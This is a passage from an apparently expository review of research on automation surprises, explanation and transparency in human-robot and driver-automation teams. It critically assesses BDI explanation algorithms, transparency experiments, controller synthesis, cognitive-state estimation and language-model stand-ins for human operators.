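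Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The researchers describe this as "three times as likely", which overstates the effect. If the ratings were coded from 1 to 5, the fitted probability of wanting an explanation is about 42% for someone who was not surprised at all, 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at 3. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, and the analysis does not seem to account for similarity between answers from the same person.

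| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that led to the action | 4.4 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.1 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.9 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.3 |
| Its overall goal | 1.6 |
| The action alone | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues then wrote two algorithms for robots built as BDI agents. One determines when the robot should explain an action by storing, for each action *a*, a set *N*(*a*) of the actions the user expects after *a*. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A programmer can add obvious next actions in advance, such as going through a door after opening it, and can keep separate sets for each user.

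The other algorithm builds the explanation. A BDI robot's plans can contain smaller plans, and each plan has conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it. The algorithm collects these conditions, then looks ahead for the first action that changes one of them. In the paper's example, a user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is standing near the table but goes to the dishwasher first. Its plan for storing a cup contains a smaller plan for opening the dishwasher, and the conditions are that the cup is used, the door is closed and the robot is holding nothing. The first action that changes one of these is opening the door. The explanation therefore amounts to "I'm going to open the dishwasher, because the cup is used, the door is closed and my hand is empty."

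The first algorithm, as printed, would miss this example. It compares only neighbouring actions within one plan, so it never checks a plan's first action, and going to the dishwasher is the first action of the smaller plan. Comparing each action with the robot's previous action, as the accompanying text describes, would solve this. The explanation also lists every condition, although the survey suggests that people would rather not hear about the empty hand.

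A bigger limitation is that the sets record only what the user has learned to expect in general, not what the user believes now. Once a car had explained that lane keeping can switch itself off, it would treat the next switch-off as expected and give no explanation, even to a driver who knows the rule but missed the change while looking in the mirror. The 2015 robot-operator study at least worked out a new expectation for each situation. Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason but did not test it on users. The survey supports their choice of when and what to explain, but nobody knows yet whether the algorithms reduce confusion.

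### Showing the operator what the agent is doing

A designer can also make the agent's state visible instead of having the machine guess what the operator believes. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) does this by extending CAN, a BDI programming language. In ordinary CAN, an agent drops a task that it cannot take any further and keeps no record of whether the task succeeded or failed. The extended version labels each task as pending, active, successful or failed.

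It also estimates progress by dividing the agent's position in its current sequence of steps by the sequence's length. A drone on the third of four steps shows 75%. If that step fails and the drone switches to the second step of a five-step alternative, the figure drops to 40%. Steps can take very different amounts of time, so 75% doesn't necessarily mean the drone is nearly done.

The programmer directs attention by writing rules of the form "if the agent believes this, it adopts that task". In the example, a drone with a faulty engine lands and parks. Its belief that it has parked then triggers the task of sending its coordinates to a human teammate. Archibald and colleagues ran a model checker on the drone's 44 states and found that the task labels were always right and that the belief always triggered the task. The proof does not cover whether the teammate reads the message, and the drone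 sends it even if the teammate already knows.

Archibald and colleagues left for later a survey of what people most need to see, and the kitchen survey has since answered part of that question for household robots. Experimenters had already studied it for military ones. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes based on a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, which draws on both situation awareness and Rao and Georgeff's BDI framework. The model sorts what an agent can show into three levels:

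- its current state, goals and plans
- its reasons
- its predictions, including how uncertain they are.

These levels correspond closely to the questions that pilots ask when automation surprises them.

| Task | Information added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of a robot that carries supplies for soldiers | Predictions, on top of plans and reasons | People understood the robot better, predicted it better and trusted it more. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further gain. |
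| Choosing a route for a convoy on an agent's advice | The reason for the advice | People accepted bad advice less readily. When the agent also gave the age of its information, the benefit disappeared. |
| Choosing between an agent's plans for several unmanned vehicles | Predictions and uncertainty | People were better at telling good plans from bad ones. In a repeat of the experiment they were again better, but slower. |

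More information usually helped, but not always. In a second convoy experiment, where participants also had information about the alternative route, the agent's reasons harmed people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. The kitchen survey also suggests that more information isn't always better, since people rated a short reason above a long list of beliefs.

These experiments are the best evidence in this area because real people used the displays, but they measured understanding, trust and decision quality, not the number of surprises. The displays also showed the same information to everyone in a given condition, so operators had to find whatever would correct a false belief themselves, which SEEV predicts a busy operator will often fail to do.

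### Computing when the car should step in

A machine can also respond by taking over some of the work. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* describes a way to compute, before the system is built, when the machine should do this. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as a car whose driver and software share control.

The method starts with a simulated driver, built in ACT-R, that follows another car on a single-lane road and keeps a safe distance. This simulation is too complicated to analyse exhaustively, so a learning program replaces it with a small state machine. The program feeds the simulated driver sequences of inputs and records the responses in a table. Each input is one of four levels of headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's speed. Each response consists of the chosen acceleration and the mental steps that led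 to it, such as reading the gap and retrieving a rule from memory. If two input sequences are followed by the same responses in every continuation tried so far, the program treats them as leading to the same state. It then tests the state machine against the simulated driver with random inputs and uses any mismatch to correct the table. The final state machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each input in each state.

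The next step is a game between the car's controller and everything it can't control: the driver, the car in front and errors in the sensors. A program called UPPAAL searches for a strategy that keeps the follower behind the car in front until it reaches its destination, whatever the other players do. If there is none, the designers can let the controller do more, for instance brake as well as warn, or refine the driver model. The strategy it found has three modes:

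| Mode | Condition | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No hazard | Applies the acceleration the driver chose |
| Advisory | Low risk | Prompts the driver to check the gap again |
| Intervention | High risk | Brakes, whatever the driver chose |

In the last step, the designers run the controller with the full ACT-R driver. If the cars collide, the small state machine is missing something important, so the designers feed that run back into the learning program and compute a new strategy. The researchers did not apply this refinement in their case study, so the guarantee covers only the 13-state driver, which can't do everything a real driver can.

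The researchers say that sample runs confirmed the intended behaviour. In one, the driver chose to speed up when dangerously close and the controller braked instead. But the excerpt they print doesn't fully match their description. The controller stays in nominal mode throughout three of the rows, and in two of these the applied acceleration is 1, although the driver had chosen to brake (−2) in one and had chosen 0 in the other. The researchers don't explain this.

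The strategy also assumes that the controller can see the driver's whole mental state. The researchers call this unrealistic, because a real car would have to infer that state from weak clues such as gaze and facial expression. The simulated driver has no beliefs about which of the three modes the controller is in, so the method can't predict whether an intervention would surprise the driver.

### A pilot who does not answer

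A human model much simpler than this can still expose a problem. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for the pilot of a small aircraft flying over a city, where tall buildings can make GPS unreliable. The assistant compares the positions given by GPS and two other sensors. If the sensor in use seems unreliable, the assistant alerts the pilot and recommends another, and the pilot agrees or disagrees.

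The researchers wrote down what each part of the system may assume about the others, including that the pilot always answers an alert. They then used a program to check what happens if the pilot doesn't. Two requirements failed. One stated that the pilot answers, so it was bound to fail. The other allowed an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot had disagreed with the alert, the sensor had only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor had been available a step earlier.

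The program found a sequence of two steps that leads to a violation. In the first step, the sensor in use becomes unreliable, and the pilot says nothing. In the second, the sensor's error has grown and the assistant is still using it, although a reliable alternative was available and the pilot never objected. The assistant was designed to wait when the pilot said nothing. But a silent pilot may be considering the alert, may not have noticed it, or may assume the assistant will deal with the problem.

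The researchers' design lets the assistant switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error meets a safety threshold. They don't report repeating the check with this rule. If only their most severe category of error meets the threshold, the rule would not remove the violation the program found, which involved the next two categories down. Five seconds is also short, given that pilots in the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues took up to 37 seconds to react to a disconnection they had noticed. A pilot who missed the alert could easily miss the switch too, and would then have a false belief about which sensor the aircraft was using.

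### When the estimate is wrong

Errors in an estimate of the operator's state affect every method that relies on it, and that state is hard to measure. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) explains that many established tests of situation awareness require an experimenter to pause the task and ask questions, which is rarely possible in real operations.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, show how good an estimate can be without such pauses. Twenty people drove a simulator with automation that they could switch on and off, on a route with construction zones. The program estimated three things about each driver: trust in the automation, perceived risk and workload. Its estimate is a set containing every combination that fits the evidence so far, and it updates this set once a second:

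new set = (old set, moved forward by one second) ∩ (states that fit whether the driver is using the automation) ∩ (states that fit the driver's own ratings, if there are new ones).

The drivers gave the ratings at stop signs and red lights. If no combination is left, the program's model of that driver must be wrong, and the program learns a new one from all the data collected so far. Detecting errors this way is a good answer to the objection, though the program detects them only after they occur.

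The results table covers 14 of the drivers. For 11 of them, the estimate agreed with at least 75% of the ratings, and for two it agreed with only half. Each driver probably gave only a few ratings in the test phase, since the percentages include values such as 50, 67 and 75. Perfect agreement can also mean little, because a broad estimate is hard to contradict. Two of the four drivers with 100% agreement had estimates that covered over a third of all possible combinations.

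The program was more impressive at predicting what drivers would do. When comparing a moment when a driver was using the automation with one when the driver was not, and predicting 60 seconds ahead, it gave the first moment the higher probability of use 82% of the time on average, compared with 76% for a standard probabilistic method and 68% for a model that received no updates. Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet used the estimates to control the automation. Trust and workload are also not beliefs about a mode, since a driver can trust lane keeping to the right degree and still not know that it is off.

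Another approach is to let the operator correct the machine. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020) criticizes earlier "associate" systems, which inferred a pilot's goals and acted to further them, because operators could not see the estimate and had difficulty changing it when it was wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm whose records the user can question and correct. The user asks why the robot can't do something, and a language model searches the robot's records for the disagreement. The robot may have no record of that kind of object or action, may not have detected this particular object, or may have recorded that some condition is not met. If it explains that it can't open a drawer because the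 drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record.

This procedure works well when the robot has the false belief, but if the user is mistaken, it copies the mistake into the robot. It also starts only when the user asks, and a driver who wrongly believes that lane keeping is on has no reason to ask.

Alerts add to workload, even when they are correct. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) therefore doesn't mention a person's false belief until the belief stops them from finishing a task. If someone wrongly thinks the apple is outside the refrigerator, the robot waits until they fail to find it and then brings it to them. Waiting is sensible in a kitchen but dangerous in a car, where a false belief about lane keeping causes no problem until the car reaches a bend. A car would have to predict the harm and warn the driver early, which would mean more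 false alarms.

Ganeriwala and colleagues reduce alerts by learning which ones the pilot wants. Their assistant gains a point when the pilot accepts an alert and loses one when the pilot rejects it. A complacent pilot could therefore train the assistant to withhold alerts. They limit this risk by always giving an alert for the most serious errors, and by showing the pilot in red and green which alerts the assistant has learned to give. However, they tested the assistant with a scripted pilot, whose preferences they describe inconsistently. In one place the preferences include a warning about every larger error, and in another they exclude a warning for the larger of two intermediate GPS errors. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant can learn from feedback, but not that it would learn the right thing from a person.

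Changing the level of automation can itself cause surprises, since each level is another mode. A driver who is used to choosing the car's acceleration may not know that the controller has moved from advising to intervening. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) argues that adapting the automation to the driver's state could prevent both overreliance and underuse, provided that drivers get enough time to regain awareness before they take back control. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends clearly announcing every change, keeping the current mode permanently visible, and showing what will trigger the next change. Showing the trigger is difficult if it is the machine's estimate of the driver. The driver can't check a rule such as "the car will intervene if it estimates that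 you are distracted", much like the hidden altitude in the Boeing 737's autopilot. A designer could make the changes easier to follow by using only a few levels and rarely switching between them.

### Language models in place of operators

Language models can play a person, so several researchers have tried using one instead of a hand-written operator model. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts of people's NASA-TLX workload ratings with the ratings of 162 people. The participants drafted emails, shopped on a website or questioned a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did a basic version, a version with a more complicated task and a version with a worse presentation.

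The forecasts were best when the model first did the task itself while role-playing as a person. Their correlation with people's average ratings then reached 0.83 on the chatbot task. That figure is inflated because it pools all six NASA-TLX scales, so just predicting that chatting takes little physical effort raises it.

The model correctly predicted that people would find both altered versions harder than the basic one. For the emails and the website, it was wrong about which altered version was harder. Shoppers found a badly arranged website more demanding than one with more complicated rules, but the model predicted the opposite. A designer who relied on the model would have fixed the wrong problem first. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) also found important differences between a language model and 30 people, although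 it used GPT-4o, now an old model. Neither study involved someone supervising a machine that can change mode by itself.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play three members of the control-room crews at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and compared the results with the historical record. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, and the real crew took about 138.

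The match is weak evidence that the simulated crew thinks like a real one. The researchers told each agent how readily to defer to authority or stick to a diagnosis. A hidden moderator steered the agents away from "historically implausible recovery". The delay could hardly have been much longer, because the simulation lasted only about 150 minutes. Even so, the simulations passed only 43.5% of the researchers' plausibility checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl. The language model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents. A fairer test would use an invented fault and no moderator, with real crews facing the same fault in a simulator.
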